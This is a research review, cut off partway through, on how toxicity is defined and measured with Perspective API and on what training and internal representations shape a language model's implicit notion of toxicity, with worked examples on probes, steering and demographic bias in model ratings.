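# Where a language model's implicit notion of toxicity comes from in its training data

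## How toxicity is defined and measured in language-model research

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. In the process, it gains some ability to distinguish toxic language from language that people accept, without being given a rule for it. Most definitions describe toxic language as language that people judge rude, disrespectful or hateful. Researchers want to know which training text the model's ability to distinguish it comes from.

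The same puzzle exists in a simpler form for toxicity classifiers, which are separate models that only score text. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which Perspective API, the best-known classifier, scored an insult at 0.97 out of 1 in English and the same insult at 0.10 in Hindi. A website that hides everything above 0.5 would hide the English comment and publish the Hindi one. The puzzle is what in the classifier's training led to such different scores.

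Slides by Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective, show a naively trained classifier giving a toxicity score of 0.82 to the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces an error of this type to the training comments. Most of the comments containing words for race, religion or gender were labeled "toxic". The labels were correct, since people online often use these words in abuse, but the classifier had learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. Google's engineers could discover this because they had the comments and the labels. Outsiders can measure the gap for the Hindi insult but can't explain it, because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, Jigsaw never documented who rated its comments or how. A language model's notion of toxicity is harder still to trace, because most of its training text has no toxicity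 labels.

### The Perspective definition

Perspective is a web service that takes in text and returns a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave ...". The service also scores narrower attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack, but research mostly uses the general toxicity score.

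On this definition a comment is toxic partly because of what it would do to a conversation, so the answer depends on who is in the conversation. The predicted effect is also shaky. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there, which is awkward if toxic posts drive people away. (Leaving a discussion and leaving a platform are different things, so the experiment doesn't refute the definition outright.)

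The people who rated the training comments for Perspective, the field's standard instrument, used a looser definition of toxicity than the published one. The published definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave the discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions to raters required only one of the two. A crude joke that everyone in the thread enjoys would therefore be toxic under the instructions but not under the published definition.

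Perspective launched in 2017 as a tool for moderating comment sections. By February 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021), and its users included the *New York Times*. It was free, it answered in about a tenth of a second, and it eventually covered 18 languages. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, brought it into the measurement of language models because they had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score and could not pay people to read it. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, kept Perspective's definition of toxicity, partly so that readers could compare their results with earlier ones. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google language model, used the same prompts and classifier and cited previous studies as precedent.

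Hartmann and colleagues counted 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 use it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter their training text, and 50 to measure online discourse. Another 83 test Perspective itself, and 18 critique it. They think Perspective became the standard because others already used it, and not necessarily because it was the most valid tool. The sequence of papers from 2020 and 2021 fits that interpretation.

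### From ratings to a score

Perspective's raters choose among "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" and "not toxic". In an example from VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, seven of ten raters call a comment toxic, and a classifier trained on such ratings might predict a 70% chance that a reader will find the comment toxic.

The training gets there by means of a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Write *y* for the share of raters who said toxic and *p* for the classifier's score. A common choice of loss is cross-entropy:

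$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

With *y* = 0.7, the loss is 0.61 if the classifier outputs 0.7, 0.69 if it outputs a noncommittal 0.5, and 0.93 if it outputs an overconfident 0.95. The loss is lowest when *p* = *y*, so training moves the score towards the share of raters who called the comment toxic. Welbl and colleagues trained their own classifier this way. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the later Perspective model, which also uses a cross-entropy loss and was trained on 38 million records with human toxicity labels. After training, the classifier scores comments that no person has rated by predicting what raters would have said.

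Researchers then usually use a threshold to turn the score into a label. Gehman and colleagues call a prompt toxic if it scores above 0.5. With that threshold, the comment that scored 0.7 gets the same "toxic" label as one that all ten raters condemned. A comment that scores 0.4 is labeled "non-toxic", although four in ten readers would be expected to object. Other studies set the threshold at 0.7, which is exactly the example comment's score.

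A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of how likely a comment is to be toxic, not how severe it is. Welbl and colleagues stress that text scored 0.7 is not necessarily more severe than text scored 0.5. A mild insult that everyone recognises as an insult can therefore score higher than a veiled threat.

Researchers disagree about whether a score of 0.7 means 70%. Gehman and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues treat the scores as calibrated, meaning that about 70% of all texts with a score of 0.7 are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated. Part of the disagreement is about the pool of text. Hartmann and colleagues report that, according to Jigsaw's documentation, the company normalised the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic. In that pool, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. In a pool where only one comment in twenty is toxic, and nothing else differs,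 the odds shrink by a factor of 19, to 7 to 57, or about 11%. This calculation is idealised, but *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey result that suggests the same problem. Only 50% of participants agreed with Perspective on content that it scored as 90% likely to be toxic. It is therefore unsafe to read a score as the literal share of people who would call a text toxic, except in the data that produced the score.

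### The shared datasets and tests

Much of the field's work uses two large collections of rated comments released by Jigsaw. The older one comes from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about articles. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, its labels are yes or no, decided by the majority of raters. The newer one, Civil Comments, holds about 2 million comments that readers left on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Its label is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic, so a comment that seven of ten raters called toxic gets a 0.7, where the older dataset would give it a 1. According to the same catalogue, the Civil Comments raters saw each comment without the one it was replying to.

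Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. Unitary, the company that made it, trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, as Hartmann and colleagues observe. Unitary warns in the documentation that Detoxify scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset from Gehman and colleagues, is used to measure how toxic a language model's writing is. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. The model receives the first half as a prompt and continues it 25 times, for up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. Perspective scores every continuation. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. *Toxicity probability*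 is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher. For GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, the toxicity probability was 0.50 on non-toxic prompts.

A model can have a roughly 50% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries even if under 3% of its continuations are toxic, assuming that all prompts carry the same risk and the tries are independent. Keeping continuations short can also cause errors. Welbl and colleagues found that cutting them off after a fixed number of tokens can split a word and leave "ass" at the end, which can set off the classifier.

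ToxiGen is a collection of statements about 13 groups of people, designed to include hateful statements that contain no slurs. A detector that has mostly learned a list of bad words will do poorly on it.

### What happens when a language model learns

Welbl and colleagues' model is small by current standards, but it was trained in the usual way and its numbers are public. In the first stage, *pretraining*, software splits the training text into tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. On text held back from training, this model's average loss was 2.40, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 9%, a good result with 32,000 candidates.

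The model has 1.4 billion adjustable numbers, called weights. After each batch of text, the training program computes the *gradient*, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Welbl and colleagues repeated this 300,000 times. No step treats toxic text differently from other text. An insult changes the weights in the same way as a recipe does, by making its tokens a little more probable given the preceding ones.

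The weights stay fixed after training, but the *activations*, the numbers that the model computes as it processes or generates text, change with the text. In this model, each token passes through 24 layers, and each layer represents it as a list of 2,048 numbers. Researchers usually look for a concept in the activations, for instance by training a simple classifier on them, called a linear probe.

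In the second stage, *post-training*, developers train the pretrained model further on examples of good responses, people's preferences between responses, or rewards. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Here people do supply opinions about what is acceptable. A chatbot's line between toxic and acceptable may therefore come partly from each stage, and its behaviour alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

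### Producing toxic text and recognising it

RealToxicityPrompts measures how often a model writes text that Perspective flags, not whether the model can recognise that such text is toxic. Perspective is the extreme case of a system that recognises toxic text without producing it. Lees and colleagues built a network with a part that reads and a part that writes, and they can remove the part that writes when the network is used for scoring. A freshly pretrained language model, by contrast, may follow an insult with another insult because similar text tends to continue that way, and it never has to classify the text as toxic or not.

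Welbl and colleagues measured the two abilities separately in one experiment. They removed every document that Perspective scored above 0.05 from the training corpus, which left 22% of the documents, and trained the same kind of model from scratch on the rest. On non-toxic prompts, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.44 to 0.17. The filtered model was also worse at predicting toxic text, with loss rising by 34% on the most toxic test documents and by 7% on the least toxic.

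Removing most of what Perspective counts as toxic more than halved one measure of toxic output but only slightly reduced how well toxicity could be detected from the model's internal representations. The researchers trained a toxicity classifier on each model's representations and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of toxic texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct (1 is perfect). The score fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

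The experiment covers only one pair of models, from 2021. Perspective, which was used to filter the corpus, tends to miss hate that depends on background knowledge, so the "clean" corpus probably still contained some. The added classifier learned from labelled examples, so the experiment shows that the information was still in the model but leaves open whether the model would have used it in its own judgements. Still, the result shows that evidence about which documents make a model write toxic text can't simply replace evidence about which documents taught it what toxic text is.

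### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company accepted new usage requests only until February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Comparisons over time were already unreliable before that, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, around 10,000 of the roughly 22,000 prompts originally rated toxic became non-toxic, though their text hadn't changed, and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark. Toxicity figures published a few years apart may therefore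 come from different models with the same name.

Until Perspective shuts down, researchers can rescore old and new outputs on the same day. After that, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which will let people check how closely a new classifier follows Perspective on old text, but the archive can't provide scores for text that models write after the shutdown.

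Perspective's definition of toxicity will remain in use after the service ends. QCRI's *Perspective API*, a page from a current suite of model tests, keeps Perspective's categories and a selection of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts, but has a judge decide whether each response is safe. Other candidates to replace Perspective are guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which check text against a policy that the user writes into the prompt. This is an improvement because the stated rule is visible. But a guard model is also a language model, so where the written policy is vague ("rude", "unreasonable"), its verdict depends on whatever notion of rudeness it learned in training.

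## What it means for a model to have its own notion of toxicity

When a guard model fills the gaps in a vague policy with its own notion of rudeness, "notion" could mean several things. It could be the model's *stated definition*, the text it writes when asked what toxic language is. It could be the pattern in its *verdicts*, the ratings or yes-or-no answers it gives on particular texts. Or it could be an *internal distinction*, a difference in the model's activations between toxic and acceptable text, which may or may not affect what the model writes. A model's *implicit notion of toxicity* is the criterion that produces its verdicts, whether or not the model can state it.

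Asking a model to define toxicity is the easiest way to study its notion of toxicity, and probably the least informative. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) collects 20 definitions of hate speech, a narrower category than toxicity. Thirteen came from research papers and two from chatbots, ChatGPT and Gemini. The paper breaks all 20 down into the same 14 building blocks, such as a target, harmful content and a list of protected traits. A chatbot can evidently produce a definition of the usual kind, but that doesn't tell us whether it uses the definition when it judges a comment.

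Melis and colleagues also found that giving a model a definition along with the text can change its verdicts, though not always for the better. They tested three small models on data that included HateCheck, a suite of 3,901 artificial test sentences. They scored each model by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text, where 100 is perfect. Llama-3 scored 84.8 on HateCheck with no definition and 76.7 with HateCheck's own definition. The higher score may partly reflect memorization, since the researchers suspect that HateCheck was in Llama-3's training data. Mistral's best score in the first round was 78.6, which it reached both with no definition and with a definition of offensive language. The researchers infer that Mistral's built-in concept of hate speech is close to offensiveness. A longer definition that mentioned implicit hate then raised its score to 81.7.

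### Four cases where the senses come apart

Suppose an employee reports harassment and quotes the slur that a colleague used. On almost any stated definition the report is acceptable, because the employee isn't attacking anyone. The closest published test uses sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it, such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" Llama-3, the best of the three models, misjudged 93.75% of these sentences. Melis and colleagues take this as a sign that models still rely on particular words or sentence structures. (The example does call somebody a bigot, so "toxic" would be a defensible verdict under a broad definition. "Hate speech" isn't, and the harassment report doesn't even contain an insult of the employee's own.)

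A friendly insult between two friends in African American English isn't toxic under Perspective's published definition, and neither is a crude joke that the whole thread enjoys. A model given only the text of the insult may still classify it as toxic. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi, 2026) cites earlier findings that insensitivity to dialect produces racial bias in hate-speech labels and in the classifiers trained on them. The model may make this error because it treats certain words as toxic wherever they occur, or because it applies a sensible criterion ("attacks a person") but mistakes the friendly insult for an attack. Even if its activations showed that it had registered the dialect, the model could still misclassify the insult.

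A polite paragraph claiming that some ethnic group is subhuman causes the opposite problem. A model that judges by tone would miss it, although one of the definitions that Melis and colleagues assembled lists "statements of inferiority" as hateful content. When the researchers added a sentence to Mistral's prompt explaining that hate can be implicit, its errors on a class of harder hateful sentences fell from 18.75% to 15.71%. So the model could, at least sometimes, recognise hate that it missed by default.

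The last case is a clinical text about sexual abuse. A current chatbot will probably call it acceptable, and it will probably also be acceptable under the chatbot's stated definition of toxicity. But a difference in activations that separates abusive from ordinary text might partly reflect subject matter and place the clinical text on the abusive side. A developer who suppressed that difference to reduce toxicity could then damage the model's medical writing, and could not have predicted this from the model's verdicts.

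### Self-diagnosis: verdicts without toxicity labels

To find out what pretraining alone teaches, researchers need models that haven't been through post-training. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) tested models that had only learned to predict text.

They placed a text in quotation marks and added a line reading "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?", followed by a line reading "Answer:". For toxicity, they replaced "a threat" with "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", which they adapted from Perspective's definition. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

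$$p(\text{toxic} \mid x) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" a probability of 0.02, the score is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. The score excludes the other 92% of the probability, which is on words that aren't an answer.

The researchers tested four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, and two sizes of Google's T5, with 2.8 and 11 billion. They chose version 1.1 of T5 because the public copies of earlier versions had already had further training on many tasks. The test texts were sentences that GPT-2 had written for RealToxicityPrompts. For each of six Perspective attributes, including toxicity, threat and profanity, they took the 10,000 sentences that Perspective scored highest and the 10,000 it scored lowest. A Perspective score above 0.5 counted as the correct "yes". (So "self-diagnosis"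 is a slightly loose name, since T5 was diagnosing GPT-2's sentences.)

Accuracy rose steeply with model size. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any attribute, while the largest averaged 72.7% and the largest T5 averaged 87.3%. The correlation with Perspective's scores was 0.51 for the largest GPT-2 and 0.74 for the largest T5. On toxicity alone, the largest GPT-2 reached 0.64, which Schick and colleagues compare with a correlation of 0.65 between human raters and Perspective in a small earlier sample. This comparison probably overstates GPT-2's performance, because a high correlation is easier to get on a test set of extreme examples.

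These figures mostly measure how well a model applies a description it is given. In the test relevant to a model's own notion, the researchers asked only whether the text contained "toxic language", without defining it. The smaller models again performed at chance. The largest GPT-2 did about as well as it had with the description, and both T5 models did reasonably well but worse than before. Large models had therefore learned a usable meaning of "toxic" from pretraining that overlapped with Perspective's but didn't match it.

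The result is evidence that models gain some knowledge of toxicity without toxicity labels, but it has limits. The researchers used 2,000 labelled examples to choose the score above which an answer counted as "yes". This could have raised the accuracy figures, but it can't explain the correlations, which don't use a cut-off. Deleting "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt also made nearly every model perform much worse. The largest limit is that the test covered only the extremes, so a model could do well by recognising swear words. It left out the cases in between, where a harassment report or a friendly insult would probably fall.

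A model trained without labels can also learn from human judgements. Web text contains plenty of people telling each other that a remark was rude, and a model that learns to predict those replies may learn what provokes them. This is a plausible guess, since Schick and colleagues didn't trace models' ability to recognise toxicity to any documents. T5's training data provides a small clue. Its developers used a list of banned words to clean the web text, so if the filter worked, T5 learned what toxic language is from data with few pages containing the most obvious examples.

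Schick and colleagues then used the same knowledge to change what the models wrote, without asking them to classify any text. They put "The following text contains" and a description of the unwanted language before a prompt, and compared the probability of each next word with and without this prefix. If a word's probability rises with the prefix, for example from 0.02 to 0.08, the model associates the word with the description, and the method makes it less likely in the actual output. The researchers say that this reduced biased text but by no means eliminated it. GPT-2 had been writing threats even though it could distinguish them from ordinary sentences, and it needed an outside procedure to apply that ability to its own writing.

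### Whose judgements the verdicts resemble

People disagree about what is offensive, so a model's ratings will be closer to some people's than to others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) measured this for 23 open-weight models. Each model rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets on a five-point scale. The study compared the probabilities each model gave to the five points with the distribution of ratings from groups of human raters.

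Their measure is the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. In one of their examples, four men and four women rated the same comment on a five-point scale. The men chose points 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women chose points 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups have the same average rating, so comparing averages would show no difference, but turning the men's distribution into the women's takes an average of one step per rater. The largest possible distance is four steps, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

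When the prompt included no demographic information, all the purely pretrained models and most of the post-trained ones were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian ones. The average gap in similarity between White and Black raters was 0.089 for the pretrained models and 0.047 for the post-trained ones. Multiplied by four, these gaps equal moving about 36% and 19% of the probability by one step. Across the three tasks combined, every model was closest to college-educated raters, and the models' similarity to men and women hardly differed.

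Pretrained models spread their probability almost evenly over the five points, and an even spread fits badly with a distribution built from very few ratings. The groups have different numbers of raters per comment, so this poor fit can widen the gaps between them. When Occhipinti and colleagues matched those numbers, most of the pretrained models kept the same order of groups, but the gaps shrank. The results therefore don't quite show that pretraining creates the lean towards White raters and post-training halves it.

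*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found a similar result with nine models, including GPT-4. Measured by the absolute difference between a model's rating and a group's rating of the same text, all nine were closer to White raters on both offensiveness and politeness. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports significant effects of race and age for GPT-4o and Claude, and the difference in offensiveness ratings grew by 0.01 points for each year of a rater's age.

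Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, disagree, concluding that under-representing particular groups isn't a substantial concern. They ran GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on four datasets with three prompts each, collected about 75,000 labels, and used regression to predict whether a model would give the same label as an individual rater. The probabilities of agreeing with one group over another were between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means no lean, and the favoured group changed from dataset to dataset. Disagreement among the human raters predicted the models' agreement far better than any demographic trait did.

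The conflict is smaller than the conclusions suggest. Sun and colleagues, Brown and colleagues, and Occhipinti and colleagues (for offensiveness and politeness) all used ratings from POPQUORN, a dataset with American raters, and all found a lean towards White raters on those ratings. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would provide, because 197 of the 262 people who rated offensiveness are White and the same few dozen others appear each time.

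Some of the remaining difference comes from how Brown and colleagues measured agreement. They put all non-White raters in one category, although in POPQUORN Black raters scored comments as more offensive than average and Asian raters didn't. They also counted a near miss on the five-point scale as disagreement, the same as a miss by four points.

The lean reversed on a set of 299 social media posts, where the models agreed more with non-White raters. But those raters had applied a narrow criterion for hate speech, whereas Brown and colleagues asked the models whether the posts were "toxic". A group that applies "hate speech" more broadly than others would look closer to the models even if everyone had the same sense of what is toxic. The evidence supports a modest lean towards White American raters on one much-used dataset, but it neither establishes nor rules out a general preference in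 the models.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) built a profile of each of four small models from the verdicts that no human rater had given for the same text. They then ranked human raters by how closely their profiles resembled the model's. If a model did not lean towards any group, about 25% of every group would be in the closest quarter. With model profiles built from three other datasets, the share was about 21 or 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, and 28 or 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The figures barely changed between models from Meta and Alibaba, so Lai and colleagues hypothesise that the bias comes from pretraining data that the models share.

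This is weak evidence about origins. Each profile has only three numbers, and the results might hardly vary between models or datasets because the method is insensitive to differences between models. When the researchers built the profiles from the same dataset as the raters, the pattern changed. For Llama-3.1-8B, 27% of the young African men were in the closest quarter, which is more than their share. The researchers also didn't vary any pretraining data, so even a strong resemblance to one group's verdicts wouldn't show that a model learned from text by that group.

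### One model, several criteria

All of these comparisons assume that a model has one default notion of toxicity, but results from prompts that name a reader cast doubt on this. Occhipinti and colleagues told models to answer as a member of a particular group. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 above the average for offensiveness, but telling post-trained models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. The post-trained models seem to contain a stereotype of who takes offence, which moved their offensiveness ratings further from those of the real Black and female raters.

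Atil and colleagues got better results from prompts of this kind. In their experiments on social media posts, naming a reader's race and gender usually made the models' judgments more accurate for that group, although no single prompt was best for every group and model. The main exception was Hispanic women, for whom the models called too few posts offensive, the opposite of the error Occhipinti and colleagues found. This may be because the prompts defined an offensive post as one that could offend "anyone". That definition is very easy to meet, and naming one particular reader plausibly makes it harder to meet.

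A model can also predict a group's judgments without sharing them. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and checked the answers against labels from at least 50 raters from each group on 120 comments. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. This is a modest standard, because on a comment that splits a group evenly, an average of three to five labels typically misses the true share by 22 to 29 percentage points. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, the one model they tested became less accurate as the groups became narrower.

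When Amin and colleagues switched on the models' reasoning modes, some estimates got substantially worse. Their reading of the reasoning text suggests that this happened because the models drifted away from estimating how many people in the group would object and instead checked the comment against a rubric. They call this "criterion drift". The criterion behind a verdict can therefore depend on the question and on whether the model reasons first, so anyone making a claim about "the model's notion of toxicity" should specify both.

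### Why a list of verdicts can't settle the criterion

Suppose the prompt and settings stay fixed. There is still a general argument that verdicts alone can't reveal the criterion, however many of them a researcher collects. Philosophers call this kind of problem *underdetermination*. It goes as follows:

1. A researcher who can only send texts and read answers has a finite list of verdicts.
2. A criterion gives a verdict on every possible text, including the ones nobody has tried.
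3. For any finite list of verdicts, more than one criterion fits.
4. If several criteria fit the list equally well, the list gives no reason to pick one of them.

The researcher therefore can't identify the model's criterion from the verdicts alone. This conclusion depends mostly on premise 3, which is easy to prove. If a criterion fits the known verdicts, reversing its verdict on one untested text gives a different criterion that fits just as well. Ten untested texts allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of verdicts.

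Most criteria made this way are silly, and a sensible researcher would ignore them. The trouble is that perfectly sensible criteria can overlap too. Imagine 100 comments and two candidate criteria: "contains a listed word", meaning a word on some list of slurs, swear words and sexual terms, and "attacks a person", which includes attacking people as members of a group. The two give the same verdict on 95 of the comments, because most attacks contain a listed word and most harmless comments don't. They differ on only five:

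| Comment | Contains a listed word | Attacks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment report that quotes a slur | Toxic | Acceptable |
| Friendly insult in African American English | Toxic | Acceptable |
| Clinical text about sexual abuse | Toxic | Acceptable |
| Polite claim that a group is subhuman | Acceptable | Toxic |
| Calm threat with no swearing | Acceptable | Toxic |

A model that only looks for listed words can score 95% on a test whose correct answers depend on whether a comment attacks a person, if the two criteria disagree on only 5 of its 100 comments. Adding 900 comments on which the criteria agree raises the score to 99.5%, but doesn't help the researcher tell which criterion the model applies. Llama-3's results on HateCheck look like a real example. Its best score was about 85, but it misjudged nearly every sentence that quoted hate to condemn it.

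The five comments are informative even if the model applies its criterion inconsistently. Suppose it follows its criterion nine times in ten. If all five verdicts match "contains a listed word", they are 9⁵, or about 59,000, times more likely under that criterion than under "attacks a person". If three match the first criterion and two match the second, the ratio is only 9. The other 95 verdicts don't affect the ratio.

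Researchers could write contrast pairs instead of collecting random comments. The two texts in a pair differ only in the feature of interest. For example, researchers could take a harassment report that quotes a slur and replace the slur with the words "a slur". If the model's verdict changes from toxic to acceptable, the word mattered. They could also keep a listed word and turn the friendly remark containing it into an attack. If each pair rules out half of the remaining candidate notions of toxicity, ten pairs can reduce 1,000 candidates to one.

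But the pairs can only distinguish between rules that somebody has thought of. With two yes-or-no features, there are four kinds of comment and 16 possible rules, and one comment of each kind is enough to find the right rule if the model is consistent. With ten features, there are 1,024 kinds of comment. A feature that isn't on the researcher's list, such as dialect, can vary unnoticed along with one that is. Editing a real sentence also rarely changes only one feature, since removing a slur usually changes the tone too. And a model that applies the rule "attacks a person" but misreads the friendly insult gives the same verdict as one that matches words. The researcher can tell those two models apart with another pair, for instance one that uses the same joke without a listed word, but only if they suspect the misreading.

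For moderation, a criterion that correctly predicts new contrast pairs may be good enough, even if other criteria also fit. The choice of criterion matters more when tracing the notion to training data, because different criteria lead to different documents. A researcher who settles on "contains a listed word" will look for pages full of slurs, and will miss the real source if the model learned its notion from arguments in which nobody swore.

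## How toxicity is represented inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can also use them to distinguish between criteria that produce the same verdicts. If the model only detects listed words, a harassment report that quotes a slur should produce activations similar to those for the slur alone, whereas a model that detects attacks should represent the two differently in at least one layer.

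Most language models keep a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads the list and adds to it. *Attention* components bring in information from earlier tokens, and *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) components transform the information already in the list. After the last layer, the list determines the probability of each possible next token.

### Probes, directions and steering

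A linear probe turns the list of numbers *x* into an estimate of how likely the text is to be toxic:

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

*w* · *x* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant *b* sets the cut-off, and σ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the output matches the labels on example texts, and leaves the language model unchanged. The weights *w* also define a direction in activation space, and text whose activations lie further along that direction gets a higher score.

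Suppose a model had only two activations, one that rises with listed words and one that rises with attacks on a person. (Real models have thousands, and each rarely corresponds to a single concept.) Toxic comments average (5, 4) and acceptable comments average (1, 1). The simplest way to get a toxicity direction is to subtract the acceptable average from the toxic one, which gives (4, 3). Researchers call this the *difference of means*. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.8, 0.6).

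On this direction, the average toxic comment scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, and the average acceptable one scores 1.4. With the cut-off halfway between them, at 3.9, the formula gives the average toxic comment a probability of 0.92. But a harassment report that quotes a slur, at (5, 1), scores 4.6, so the probe wrongly classifies it as toxic. A polite claim that some group is subhuman, at (1, 4), scores 3.2 and is wrongly classified as acceptable. The second activation alone would have classified both correctly. The direction also gives weight to listed words because they usually accompany attacks in the labelled comments.

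*Steering* changes the activations while the model runs. To make text less toxic, researchers subtract a multiple of the direction *d*:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x - \alpha d$$

With α = 5, the average toxic comment moves from (5, 4) to (1, 1), the same point as the average acceptable comment. The harassment report moves to (1, −2), which is not close to either average. Activations that the model does not normally produce can make its writing worse, so steering experiments need to measure text quality as well as toxicity.

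### The toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied these tools to GPT-2 medium, a pretrained model with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token. They trained a probe on the last layer's activations, averaged over each comment, using 561,808 Jigsaw comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe correctly classified 94% of the tenth of the comments they had held back. This may be only a small improvement over a trivial baseline, since a probe that called every comment non-toxic would be right 90% of the time if nine in ten comments were non-toxic.

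They then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that write toxic language. An MLP layer consists of neurons (4,096 per layer in this model), each with two sets of weights. The *key vector* **k** determines when the neuron fires, and the *value vector* **v** is what it adds to the residual stream:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = f(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot x)$$

Here *f* is a fixed function that keeps most neurons close to zero. A value vector has as many numbers as the probe, so the researchers could compare the two by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. They selected the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe.

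Each value vector raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others, so one can list the words it promotes. One vector in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". One in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "unacceptable". Another in layer 19 promotes sexual terms.

It is hard to call all of these promoted words toxic. The sexual terms could also appear in a clinical text about abuse, and people use "shameful" and "unacceptable" to condemn bad behaviour at least as often as to behave badly. This fits the guess that models learn about rudeness partly from people complaining about it, although we can't tell from a list of promoted words which documents led the model to group them.

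To check that the vectors affect the model's writing, Lee and colleagues subtracted them from the last layer while GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen because they provoke extremely toxic text. The average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.245 when they subtracted the probe direction, and to 0.305 when they subtracted a single value vector. The model also became slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, where its *perplexity* (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24.

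### Preference training leaves the vectors in place

The best-known finding of Lee and colleagues is about *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common post-training method. DPO uses pairs of continuations for the same prompt, and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other while penalising large departures from the original model. Lee and colleagues used 24,576 pairs. GPT-2 wrote both continuations in each pair, and the researchers used their Jigsaw probe to push one of them towards toxicity, so no person chose between them.

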